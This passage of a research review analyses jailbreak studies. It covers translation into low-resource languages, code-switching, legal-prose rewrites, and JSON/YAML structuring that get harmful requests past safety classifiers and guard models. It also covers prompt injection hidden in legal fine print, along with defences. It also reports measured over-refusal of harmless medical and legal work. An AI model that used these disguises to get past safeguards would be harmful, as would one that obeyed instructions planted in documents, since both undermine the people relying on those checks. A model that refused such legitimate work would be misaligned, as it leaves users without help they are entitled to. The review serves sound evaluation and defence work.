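To find out whether better translations would help, Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversations themselves. The abstract reports that the average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The table of results gives a smaller gain:

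| Language | Fixed script | Human conversation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | 15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | 20.04 |
| Swahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | 0.99 |
| Zulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | 12.65 |
| Xhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | 12.31 |
| Simple average | 59.84% | 72.11% | 12.27 |

The 59.8% figure is a simple average across the five languages, but the 75.8% figure is not. It may instead be calculated by pooling all the human conversations, which would give more weight to languages with more of them. If both figures were simple averages, the gain would be about 12 points instead of 16.

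Better translation can't be the whole reason for that gain either, because English needed no translation and still rose by 15 points. Unlike the script, people could adapt to the model's replies. The two columns also seem to cover different models. The scripted percentages fit 385 conversations per language, or 55 with each of seven models (176 of 385 is 45.71%), but the people talked to only three models, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven. This comparison is too weak to support the claim that translation quality is "the critical factor".

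### What explains the disagreement

Model generation is the obvious candidate, and it does explain why GPT-4's results from 2023 look so bad beside those of 2026. But results also differ widely when the model stays the same. Three studies tested Llama 3.1 8B with translated requests and no other jailbreak:

| Study | Requests | What counts as a failure | High-resource result | Lower-resource result |
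|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) | 75 from HarmBench | an unsafe answer | 0% in English | 10.7% in Swahili and in Bengali |
| Atil and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | an answer that GPT-4o judges unsafe | 6.0% in English | 45.0% in Swahili, 54.0% in Bengali |
| Ifebi and colleagues | 385 from AdvBench | any answer that isn't a refusal | about 8%, average of five languages | over 70%, average of nine languages |

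All three studies test the same model with the same disguise and find a gap, so the gap is well established for this model. Its size is uncertain, because the rate for lower-resource languages ranges from about a tenth to more than two thirds.

Different definitions of failure probably account for much of the difference. Ifebi and colleagues counted an answer as a failure whenever their automated judge did not classify it as a refusal. They removed answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that only translates the request back into English would pass that filter. Vicuna gave many such replies in the test by Nguyen and colleagues.

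Both studies also tested Qwen 2.5 7B in Swahili with requests from AdvBench, and the results support the same conclusion. Ifebi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 96%, while Atil and colleagues, whose judge has a separate category for invalid answers, report 36%. A small model that barely knows Swahili is unlikely to give harmful help in 96% of cases.

Results also depend on which requests are tested. *A Translational Note* dropped its 25 requests for copyrighted text because they measured the model's ability instead of its safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. The paper's most striking result, 24% for one group of Yoruba requests, is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

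The choice of metric doesn't explain the gap between Migone's results and the reassuring ones, however. If a model handles 90% of requests safely in English, a conditional bypass rate of 21.9% means that at least 0.9 × 21.9%, or about 20%, of all requests led to an unsafe answer after translation. That is still far above the rates Zhang and colleagues found for Claude and GPT, so the difference must come from the models, the requests, the judging or the languages.

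The choice of languages is a likely reason that studies disagree. The low-resource group in MultiJail consists of Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have large populations and have appeared in published safety tests since 2023, so developers have had both the reason and the material to improve safety in them. Migone tested 78 languages, and the Welo Data release of 2026 places the greatest problems in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families, most of whose languages appear in few other tests. It is quite possible that the gap has closed in the languages researchers usually test but remains open in others. However, Marx and Dunaiski found low attack success rates for single messages in Zulu and Xhosa, which are Niger-Congo languages, although they used a small set of well-translated prompts.

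Marx and Dunaiski report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation scores and success, while Zhang and colleagues find that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, the difficulty specific to a prompt in one language. These results conflict less than they seem to. Correlations as high as Marx and Dunaiski's are unlikely to come from individual conversations, which either succeed or fail, so they probably compare averages for a few languages that differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues used prompts translated by people, so most of the translations were decent. Quality therefore varied too little to explain much of the variation in τ, even if a really bad translation ruins a prompt.

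Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the hardest cases. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming it up. A model that answers that question has not failed, but a judge that compares the answer with the English original might count it as a failure.

On balance, translating a harmful request into a commonly tested language is seldom enough on its own to get help from the most advanced commercial models now, but it still often works on small open ones. Nobody can yet say with confidence how well it works in dozens of less studied languages, because the main evidence comes from a study in which a vendor had an interest and which had an acknowledged problem with translations.

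### Mixed languages and changed scripts

People who speak several languages often mix them in a sentence, as in "When does the umtapo wezincwadi open?" Linguists call this code-switching. Multilingual people also transliterate, writing one language in the script of another. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, and a Russian without a Cyrillic keyboard might write "Kogda otkryvaetsya biblioteka?" for "When does the library open?"

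Ifebi and colleagues tested both, alongside ordinary translation. For code-switching, they translated only the words that made a request harmful and left the rest in English. The lowest-resource languages still had fairly high non-refusal rates, for example 62% in Zulu with the model Aya and 85% with Llama. The rate of harmful help is probably lower, since not every non-refusal is harmful. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that the model can easily understand most of the sentence, while the words that would normally trigger a refusal are in a language with little safety training.

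Transliteration had an erratic effect, raising the rate to almost 100% for some languages in non-Latin scripts, including Korean, and lowering it to zero for French and Yoruba with two of the models. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the script. The Yoruba result is odd, though, because Yoruba already uses Latin letters. Transliteration should do little more than remove its accents and dots, yet for Qwen the rate fell from 75% to zero. Either those marks matter enormously or the measurement was faulty, and the data should be checked before anyone builds a defence on them.

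*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) found that mixing languages also lowered the detection rates of safety classifiers separate from the main model. A tester should therefore include mixed and transliterated text even when a system does well in each language separately. Software can try to restore transliterated text to its usual script before the check, but it may guess wrong, as it can with leetspeak.

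### Refusing harmless questions

A model can also be too cautious in a low-resource language and refuse ordinary users' harmless questions. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often four commercial models refused open medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

These rates are small, but GPT-4o's differ by language. The harmless prompts in a test set should therefore cover every language tested, preferably with questions that people in a country where the language is spoken would ask.

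### Choosing languages and checking translations

No one can test AI models in all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, suggests dividing the languages into tiers. A few priority languages get the full set of tests, a larger group gets basic ones, and the remaining low-resource languages get a minimum check. The brief bases this division on numbers of speakers, language families, scripts, available data and the places where likely attackers operate.

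For jailbreaks, it recommends testing a wider range of languages than ordinary use would suggest, since an attacker can pick any language, including one that none of the system's customers speak. A company whose chatbot serves South Africa might test Zulu, Xhosa and Afrikaans in depth because its users write in them. It could then add Amharic for its different script, a few rarely tested languages from the families that Migone's study points to, and text that mixes Zulu with English.

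The Forum also advises testing the main model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether the weaker safety in languages other than English comes from the model, the classifiers around it, or both.

The tester then needs accurate translations of the requests in each language. A common check is back-translation, in which software translates the text back into English and compares it with the original. Marx and Dunaiski scored the match in three ways and kept only prompts that beat the average for their language by one standard deviation on all three. This removes many bad translations, but a score based on matching words also penalizes accurate ones, such as when "When does the library open?" comes back as "What time does the library open?" Bad translations can also pass, because the second translation can reverse an error in the first, for instance when the software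 renders an English idiom word for word in both directions. A strict threshold also leaves mostly simple sentences, which may not be typical of what attackers write.

Native speakers are a better check, even for data they have supposedly approved already. Zhang and colleagues had speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 translations from MultiJail on a scale from 1 to 5. Forty were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, a total of 11%, although MultiJail was supposed to have native translations. The speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually large gaps between languages and saw a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrasing that sounded less threatening in the other language.

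Requests written directly in the language avoid some of this. Mustafa and Wu's *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that they often miss linguistic variation and culturally specific harm. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark is a recent effort to do better. Its contributors submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, of which the organisers kept 4,216, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (July 2026). The organisers have published no results for particular models. Many of the tests rely on role play or hypothetical scenarios, so a failure on one of them doesn't show that the language was the cause unless the tester also tries a matching English version.

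Automated judges can also be less reliable in some languages than in others. The Forum's brief summarises a joint test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with partners from seven other countries and the European Union. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, covering five kinds of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest safeguard, especially outside English. Automated judges disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is a well-resourced language, so plentiful training text doesn't guarantee that a judge is reliable.

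People also disagree with each other when labelling answers. In *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests for African languages, three native speakers labelled each of 250 answers per language. All three gave different labels for 36 of the Amharic answers (14%) but only 4 of the Igbo answers, so a difference of a few points between the two languages means very little. The Forum therefore recommends publishing the rate of disagreement next to the results and giving separate figures for each language, script and type of harm instead of a single total.

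## Legal and bureaucratic prose

A request in legal prose leaves nothing to decode, respell or translate. Its tokens are common English words and its spelling is correct, so neither a count of characters per token nor a table of look-alike letters would pick it out. Here is the question about the library again, drafted as a clause in a contract:

> The Provider shall, on receipt of this notice, furnish the Enquirer with particulars of the hour at which the Premises, being the building described in Schedule 2 in which printed works are held for loan to residents, shall first admit the public on any Working Day.

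"When does the library open?" has five words, and the clause has 46.

### Why a classifier may miss it

The clause contains neither "library" nor "open", so it would get past the imaginary classifier from earlier, which learned to block questions about opening hours by looking for those two words. Such replacements are common in contracts, which usually define a term once ("the Premises") and then use only that term. In a long contract the definition may be many pages away, and a classifier that scores the document in pieces would then score the clause without it.

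The long sentence also puts 19 words between its key terms, "premises" and "admit", which replace "library" and "open". A current large model can follow a sentence like this. A small classifier trained mostly on short questions has had less training on such sentences, though it is unclear how much sentence length alone matters.

A request written in legal prose also resembles legitimate legal documents, which often discuss crimes. A statute defines theft, an indictment recounts a particular theft, and a judgment may describe injuries in detail. A company that serves lawyers has to let all of these through. If the classifier's training data contain many legal documents labelled safe, it may learn to treat phrases such as "pursuant to" and "the said" as signs of harmlessness.

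Legal software can make a related mistake, treating a rule that a decision only mentions as one the court applied. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) describes a system that detects which legal rules French courts applied in their decisions. Of its 66 false positives, 37 came from passages that contained the language of a rule the court had not applied, often because one of the parties had echoed it in a claim. The human annotators had disagreed about 45 of the 66. A safety classifier similarly has to distinguish a text that mentions a crime from one that asks for help with it.

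### Instructions hidden in legal documents

Someone can also hide instructions to the model in a legal document, which security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose a lawyer uploads a lease that somebody else wrote and asks for a summary, and the small print includes an instruction for any software reading it to describe the flat as sunny. This calls for different defences, because the lawyer's request is innocent and the lawyer is the victim.

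Kilpatrick's law firm alert *Prompt Injection Hacking* warned in July 2026 that hidden instructions can lead document-review tools to wrong conclusions. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* notes that someone hid instructions to AI in a legal filing. Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* reports that hidden instructions styled as legal notices misled many, but not all, of the models tested. TechTalks covered the report in July 2025 in *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety*. Pangea's report also promotes the company's own product for detecting such instructions.

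A system has to check the documents it reads for instructions addressed to the model, whoever wrote them. When the user's own request is in legal prose, the system has to work out what the user wants.

### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

The closest thing to a large test of bureaucratic requests is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), from the Rome group behind the poetry study. The group took harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark and had the model DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite them in five styles. One is bureaucratic and administrative language, and the others draw on folk tales, archaic theology, textual interpretation and stream of consciousness. The new benchmark has 7,047 items, and the paper gives results for 31 models available by April 2026.

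The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14%. The paper also gives an "overall" rate of 55.75% without explaining the difference. The 55.75% figure matches the simple average of the 31 models' rates, while 55.14% probably pools all the answers, giving more weight to models with more answers. The paper labels 55.14% as the combined rate for rewritten prompts, so it is the right one to compare with 3.84%.

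If these two rates cover the same requests, they also put the conditional bypass rate between 53% and 57%. The models handled 96.16% of the original requests safely. The rate is (55.14 − 3.84) / 96.16 if every request that succeeded in its original form also succeeded when rewritten, and 55.14 / 96.16 if none did.

The models differed enormously:

| Provider | Models | Lowest success rate, rewritten prompts | Highest |
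|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 9.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 25.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 4 | 22.5% (GPT-5.4 Mini) | 59.5% (GPT-OSS 20B) |
| MiniMax | 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen | 5 | 29.3% (Qwen 3.5 27B) | 63.8% (Qwen 3 Max Thinking) |
| xAI | 2 | 54.2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 77.2% (Grok 4.20) |
| Meta | 2 | 61.5% (Llama 4 Scout) | 63.6% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| ByteDance | 3 | 62.5% (Seed 2.0 Lite) | 72.0% (Seed 2.0 Mini) |
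| Mistral AI | 2 | 65.2% (Mistral Small) | 79.8% (Mistral Large) |
| Google | 4 | 68.4% (Gemma 4 31B) | 81.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Z.ai | 2 | 72.3% (GLM 5.1) | 75.3% (GLM 5 Turbo) |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 72.6% (DeepSeek R1) | 74.5% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 74.1% (Kimi K2.5) | 74.1% |

A provider's average can obscure large differences between its models. OpenAI's average is about 42%, but its two GPT-5.4 models scored 22.5% and 30.2%, while its two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, scored 59.5% and 55.6%. The largest increase for any provider was Kimi K2.5's, which rose 72.5 points from a starting rate of under 2%. A model that refuses nearly all plain requests may therefore still comply with rewritten ones.

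Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answers judged harmful about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The percentages in this category seem to be based on about 45 requests, and by the rule of three, zero harmful answers in 45 is compatible with a true rate as high as 6% or 7%. The researchers used the providers' public interfaces, so they couldn't tell whether refusal training or a separate classifier stopped the requests.

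The paper's text gives no separate rate for the bureaucratic style, but the rate lies between the highest of the five, 64.68% for theology, and the lowest, 36.83% for stream of consciousness. If each style contributed about the same number of answers, the three remaining styles must average 58%. Since none of them exceeds 64.68%, the bureaucratic rate would be at least about 45%.

### What the benchmark can't separate

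Every rewrite changes the style of a request and also gives the model an analytical task to perform on the text. A model might answer because it failed to recognise the harm under the bureaucratic wording, or because the task took precedence over refusing. Wei and colleagues call the first failure mismatched generalisation and the second competing objectives, and Galisai and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to exploit both. So even an exact figure for the bureaucratic style would not measure the effect of register alone.

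To separate the effects of the wording and the task, a tester would need two more versions of each request, one in plain wording with the task and one in bureaucratic wording without it. If the plain version with the task succeeded about as often as the full rewrite, the bureaucratic wording would have added little.

The judging probably inflated the rates as well. Three models labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. All three were also among the models tested, and one, DeepSeek V3.2, had written the prompts. The judges had to label an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. Human reviewers were to see only answers flagged as uncertain or without a majority, and three judges choosing between two labels will nearly always produce a majority.

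The same judges labelled only 3.84% of the answers to the original requests unsafe, so strictness alone can't explain the gap. But a long analysis of a text about a crime is much harder to label than a plain refusal, so the rule about uncertainty will affect it more often. Unlike StrongREJECT, this benchmark doesn't grade how specific or convincing an answer is, so 55.14% is not the share of requests that produced useful help.

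There is little evidence about legal jargon alone. SORRY-Bench found that rewording requests in technical terms made eight older models comply more often, but technical terms differ from legal ones. Pinneri and Louizos included legalese among the styles that led a classifier to reverse its verdicts on harmless answers, but their reported rate combines four styles. Neither result shows how often a harmful request drafted as a contract clause gets past a current input classifier.

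Testers can start with the existing material and add the missing versions. The *AHB* page in Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI evaluations, explains how to run the benchmark and warns users to review the code first because outside developers maintain it.

### What changes inside the model

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, the study of verse mentioned earlier, gives some idea of what a change of style does inside a model. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-14B about 2,400 harmful requests, half in prose and half in verse. For the first 50 tokens of each answer, they recorded the model's attention, which is how much weight it gives each earlier token when choosing the next one. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose requests and 46.9% of the verse requests.

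The researchers condensed each record into 72 numbers and trained probes on them. One probe distinguished requests in verse from requests in prose with 98.5% accuracy. Two others predicted whether the answer would be unsafe, with only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse. Guessing would have scored about 50% for prose, and always guessing "safe" would have scored 53% for verse.

The 98.5% figure may be partly due to length. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and a model gives each token less attention when the prompt has more of them. The researchers averaged the attention weights within each group of tokens, which corrects for the size of the group but not for the length of the whole prompt. A fairer test would compare poems with prose of the same length. A test of legal prose would need the same control, since a contract clause is usually far longer than the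 question it replaces.

A smaller experiment in the paper bears more directly on legal prose. The researchers added or removed poetic devices one at a time in 30 pairs of requests. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. In all seven, to make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that typically trigger a refusal, and this caused the change rather than the rhyme itself. They then found that moving the explicit words from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes, while substituting fairly neutral words did not.

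If this carries over to legal prose, replacing "library" with "the Premises" may matter more than using "shall", "being" and a long sentence. This is a guess based on 30 pairs of texts in a different style and one model, run with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A tester could check it by scoring two legal versions of each request, one that keeps the original key words and one that replaces them.

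### Plain-language summaries

A defender can have a language model summarize the text in a sentence or two, then score both the summary and the original. For the clause above, a good summary would be "The user asks what time the library opens". As with decoded text, the system blocks the request if either score crosses the threshold.

The classifier still needs the original text, because a summary can omit the detail that matters. "The user asks when a building admits visitors" is a fair summary of the clause, but a classifier looking for questions about libraries would let it through. The summarising model may soften a harmful request or decline to summarise it. It might also follow instructions hidden in the text, so it needs clear directions to report any requests without carrying them out.

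Decoded Base64 can be checked exactly by encoding it again, but no such check exists for a summary. For important cases, a second model can compare the summary with the original and list anything missing.

In an invented example, a classifier misses 40% of harmful requests in legal prose, and also misses the summary in a quarter of those cases. Checking both reduces the miss rate from 40% to 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. But if each score wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless texts, the two together can block up to 0.2%, twice the limit in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Staying within 0.1% would require a higher threshold for blocking on one or both scores, which would let more harmful requests through.

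The evidence for this defence is indirect because it comes from research on models that judge the quality of other models' answers. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) reports that having a helper model remove stylistic features before the judge reads an answer can work in some simple cases. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested a trained component that helps judges of research ideas look past presentation. The component generally made judges better at recognising substance, but its effect on their style bias varied between judges. Summaries are therefore worth trying for safety classifiers, but a developer should measure the benefit before relying on them.

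Summarising every request would take a lot of compute. The verse probe suggests that unusual style may be easy to recognise even when harm is not. If a small, fast detector can pick out legal prose, the system can summarise only those texts. The detector shouldn't block anything, because nearly all the legal prose that people send to chatbots will be legitimate.

### Testing on real legal documents

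Lawyers, courts and ordinary tenants all need help with legal text, and much of it concerns violence or fraud. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, measured how often small open models refuse such work. They chose models that a law office could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. From 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, they took 1,652 paragraphs describing the facts and asked the models to extract the key information. They did this with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. These are the shares refused:

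| Model | English | English, with court role | French | French, with court role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Two of the four models refused almost nothing, so even a small model can handle descriptions of crime without blocking them. But the test included no harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether these two would miss one written in legal prose.

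The court role made Llama perform far worse in English. Users who truthfully explain why they are asking can therefore be more likely to be refused, and a test without such explanations would miss this.

Gemma's results show why it is worth testing on real documents. It refused about 6% of artificial French prompts that only sound harmful, even without the court role, but only 0.4% of real French court paragraphs. The tasks also differed, so the text alone doesn't explain the gap, but a tester who had used only the artificial prompts would have expected far more refusals of real judgments.

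These are refusals by the main model. Blocks by a separate classifier have to be counted separately, and such a classifier may do badly on dense professional text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic classifier that wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder collection. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble understanding the questions. Legal text could cause similar errors, but the chemistry results don't measure how often.

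A useful test set would contain contracts, statutes, indictments and judgments, each with a request that a lawyer or client might make, such as to summarise it, translate it or explain a clause. Statutes on violence and fraud should make up a large share, because almost any classifier would produce few false positives on ordinary leases. If a classifier flagged none of 1,652 harmless texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.18% by the rule of three. A tester who wants to confirm a limit of 0.1% needs well over 3,000 paragraphs, preferably from many different documents, because paragraphs from the same judgment resemble each other.

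## Nested JSON, YAML and other data formats

JSON stores each piece of information as a name and a value. Here is a question about train times as a sentence, as flat JSON and as JSON three levels deep:

> When does the last train leave York?

```json
{"want": "time", "subject": "last train", "action": "leave", "place": "York"}
```

```json
{
  "query": {
    "want": {"detail": "time"},
    "subject": {"kind": "train", "which": "last"},
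    "event": {"action": "leave", "place": "York"}
  }
}
```

Both JSON versions keep the main words of the question but drop the grammar that connects them. Suppose a company wanted to block questions about train departures, and its classifier checked one field at a time. The fields in the nested version contain "time", "train", "last", "leave" and "York". None of these alone is a question about departures, because the subject (the train), the action (leaving) and the object (York) are in separate fields.

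Checking combinations of fields isn't practical, because the number of pairs grows from 10 with five fields to 4,950 with 100. Scoring every field also multiplies false positives, as scoring all 25 Caesar shifts would. With the same 0.1% error rate, a classifier would block about 9.5% of harmless 100-field records.

A classifier that reads the whole record at once receives all the words, but it has to work out from the braces and labels that the train leaves York. The labels can also contain most of the meaning, as in `{"last_train_from": "York", "time": null}`, where the only text value is "York".

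Data formats are another case of mismatched generalisation. *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that models from late 2024 refused harmful requests less often when the requests were written in formal syntax, and attributed this to safety training that covers familiar forms of text better than unfamiliar ones.

### What YAML adds

YAML, a common format for configuration files, uses indentation where JSON uses braces. It also has shortcuts that a parser, the software that turns the file into data, resolves as it reads:

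```yaml
station: &s York
question: >
  When does the last
  train leave this station?
place: *s
```

Here `&s` attaches a label to "York", and the alias `*s` copies the word to another field. The `>` joins the lines below it into one. The parser reads the question as "When does the last train leave this station?" and the place as "York". A keyword filter that searched the raw file for "last train" would find nothing, because a line break separates the two words.

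Different parsers can also read the same file differently. Under version 1.1 of YAML, an unquoted 22:15 is a number in base 60, so a parser converts the departure time to 1335 (22 × 60 + 15). Under version 1.2, it remains the text "22:15". Parsers discard comments, the notes that follow a # sign, but a language model given the raw file reads them like any other text. A safety system that checked only the parsed data would miss anything in the comments.

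### How guards react to a change of format

The best evidence on formats comes from tests of guards, the classifiers that check what an AI agent is about to do. An agent acts through tool calls, structured instructions to other software, for example to reserve a hotel room. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used software to rewrite these calls from JSON into Python code and shell commands, then parse each version back to confirm that the tool and its values had not changed. As a control, it also added blank spaces to the original calls, because some guards change a few verdicts even when only the spacing differs.

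These are the results for shell commands on one benchmark, with 868 harmless actions and 352 unsafe ones. The first five guards are specialised models, and the last two are general models with instructions for judging:

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in JSON | Change in shell form (points) | Change in unsafe actions caught (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
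| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The unfamiliar format made four of the five specialised guards block far more harmless actions, but it didn't help unsafe actions get past the guards. This is only indirect evidence about disguised requests, because the user's request stayed in its original wording. StepGuard's stability may come from its training on pairs with the same context and different actions, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to tell.

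A guard's skill at reading structured data seems to matter a lot. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 guards on more than 1,000 records of agents' tool calls, with planted faults of 12 kinds. The guards' performance correlated with their scores on benchmarks for turning structured data into text (0.79, where 1 is perfect), but hardly at all with their resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. Seven of the 12 kinds were technical errors, such as an invented tool name, rather than attacks or leaks of private data, so the correlation may be weaker for harmful requests. The result is still a good reason not to choose a classifier for JSON traffic by its score on plain-English jailbreaks.

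### How formats change a model's answers

Someone who sends a request as JSON may want the answer in JSON too, and this can make the answer worse. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard maths problems and asked for either free-form reasoning or a detailed JSON record:

| Model | Correct, free-form | Correct, JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
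| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 41% of its accuracy and GPT-4o-mini lost 45% by the jailbreak tax formula, although nobody had tried to jailbreak either model. The causes differed. Haiku hit the 2,048-token limit in 49% of its JSON answers, and it got 84.0% right with a limit of 8,192. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and barely improved with a higher one. Fan thinks that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with reasoning.

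The result for Sonnet is less reliable than it looks. In two later runs with the same detailed schema (the description of the fields an answer must contain), Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the lower scores to changes in the provider's service, which is possible but hard to check from outside.

Letting the models reason freely before they filled in the JSON recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. The same may apply to a safety classifier that writes its verdict in JSON. Developers of small classifiers should test whether they judge better when they reason first and format afterwards.

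Formats also differ from one another. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", and scored how unusual each answer was among those of the other models:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. The average in ordinary chat was 1.80 bits, as if a typical answer matched about 29% of the rest. Parikh then asked for the same answers in five formats:

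| Format requested | Change in average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 |
| XML | −0.23 |
| YAML | −0.09 |
| CSV | −0.09 |
| Square brackets | +0.13 |

The changes for YAML and CSV were not statistically significant. Individual models' answers could still change completely. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat, but always did in JSON. Parikh suspects that training in tool use, where models answer in JSON and XML, causes most of the difference. The study used only one wording per format and didn't measure safety, but its results make it risky to assume that a model tested in JSON will behave the same in YAML.

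There is almost no evidence on YAML or on nesting depth alone. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested neither. Fan compared simple schemas with complex ones, and Haiku's accuracy was 90.3% with the lightest schema that left room for reasoning and 55.3% with the heaviest. But the heaviest schema was about 15 times as long and had more fields, so the difference can't be attributed to nesting.

A tester could fill this gap by using software to write the same requests in JSON and YAML, nested one, three and five levels deep. Deeper records also contain more labels, which could affect the results on their own. A flat record with names such as "query.subject.kind" keeps those labels without the nesting, so comparing it with the nested version would help separate the two effects.

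### Parsing and rebuilding

A defender can put the scattered pieces back together before the classifier scores them:

1. Find any JSON, YAML, XML or CSV in the request and parse it with software that only reads data. Some YAML parsers can also run code, so this feature must be off.
2. Collect every text value together with its path, which is the chain of labels leading to it.
3. Rebuild a plain sentence from the paths and values.
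4. Do the same for any output schema the user has supplied.
5. Classify the rebuilt text and the raw text, and block the request if either score crosses the threshold.
6. Stop at fixed limits on depth and size, and send anything beyond them to a slower check.

For the nested question about the train, the second step gives this list:

| Path | Value |
|---|---|
| query.want.detail | time |
| query.subject.kind | train |
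| query.subject.which | last |
| query.event.action | leave |
| query.event.place | York |

Printing this list as it stands is the safest way to rebuild the text, because nothing gets lost. A language model can rewrite it as "When does the last train leave York?", which is closer to most classifiers' training data, but the model may soften or omit something, as it can when it summarises legal prose.

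The software has to keep each value's path, because otherwise `{"from": "York"}` and `{"to": "York"}` would both become "York" and no later step could tell them apart. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a reconstruction cannot restore anything the extraction dropped. The raw text therefore needs its own score.

Their defence also uses such losses as a warning sign. One step extracts the structure of a request, another rebuilds the request from that structure alone, and a third compares the result with the original. A separate step checks the original for harmful intent, and the system blocks the request if either the comparison or this check fails. They tested it on 2,600 prompts from CodeAttack, 1,560 of which spread their content over Python lists, stacks or strings. On these prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model,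 fell from 15.2% to 0.1%. On a set of role-play jailbreaks, the rate fell only from 42.8% to 24.9%, as expected, because the method looks for hidden structure.

The defence wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions, about 22 times the 0.1% limit in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its measured advantage over other defences is also doubtful, because something in the test's set-up probably made one of them, Llama Guard 3, far stricter than usual. Llama Guard 3 supposedly led to refusals of 83% of ordinary instructions in that test, but it blocked only 23 of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics in the cipher tests described earlier.

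The classifier should also check the output schema, because a user can put the question there. The message might be only "Fill in this record for York", while the schema contains a field called "last_departure". Many providers accept the schema as a separate setting, so a classifier that receives only the messages would miss it.

Size limits have to apply to the expanded data. In YAML, a list can contain ten aliases for another list, which can contain ten aliases for a third. Nine such levels turn a file of a few hundred characters into a billion entries. A text value can also contain a second JSON record or a Base64 string. The system then repeats the steps on that value, up to a fixed limit like the one for repeated decoding.

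### Broken syntax and truncation

Most parsers reject a JSON record if a single bracket is missing, but a language model can usually still read it. If a safety system skipped the rebuilding step whenever parsing failed, one typing error would remove that protection. Blocking everything that fails to parse would be worse, since people often paste broken JSON into a chatbot to find the error.

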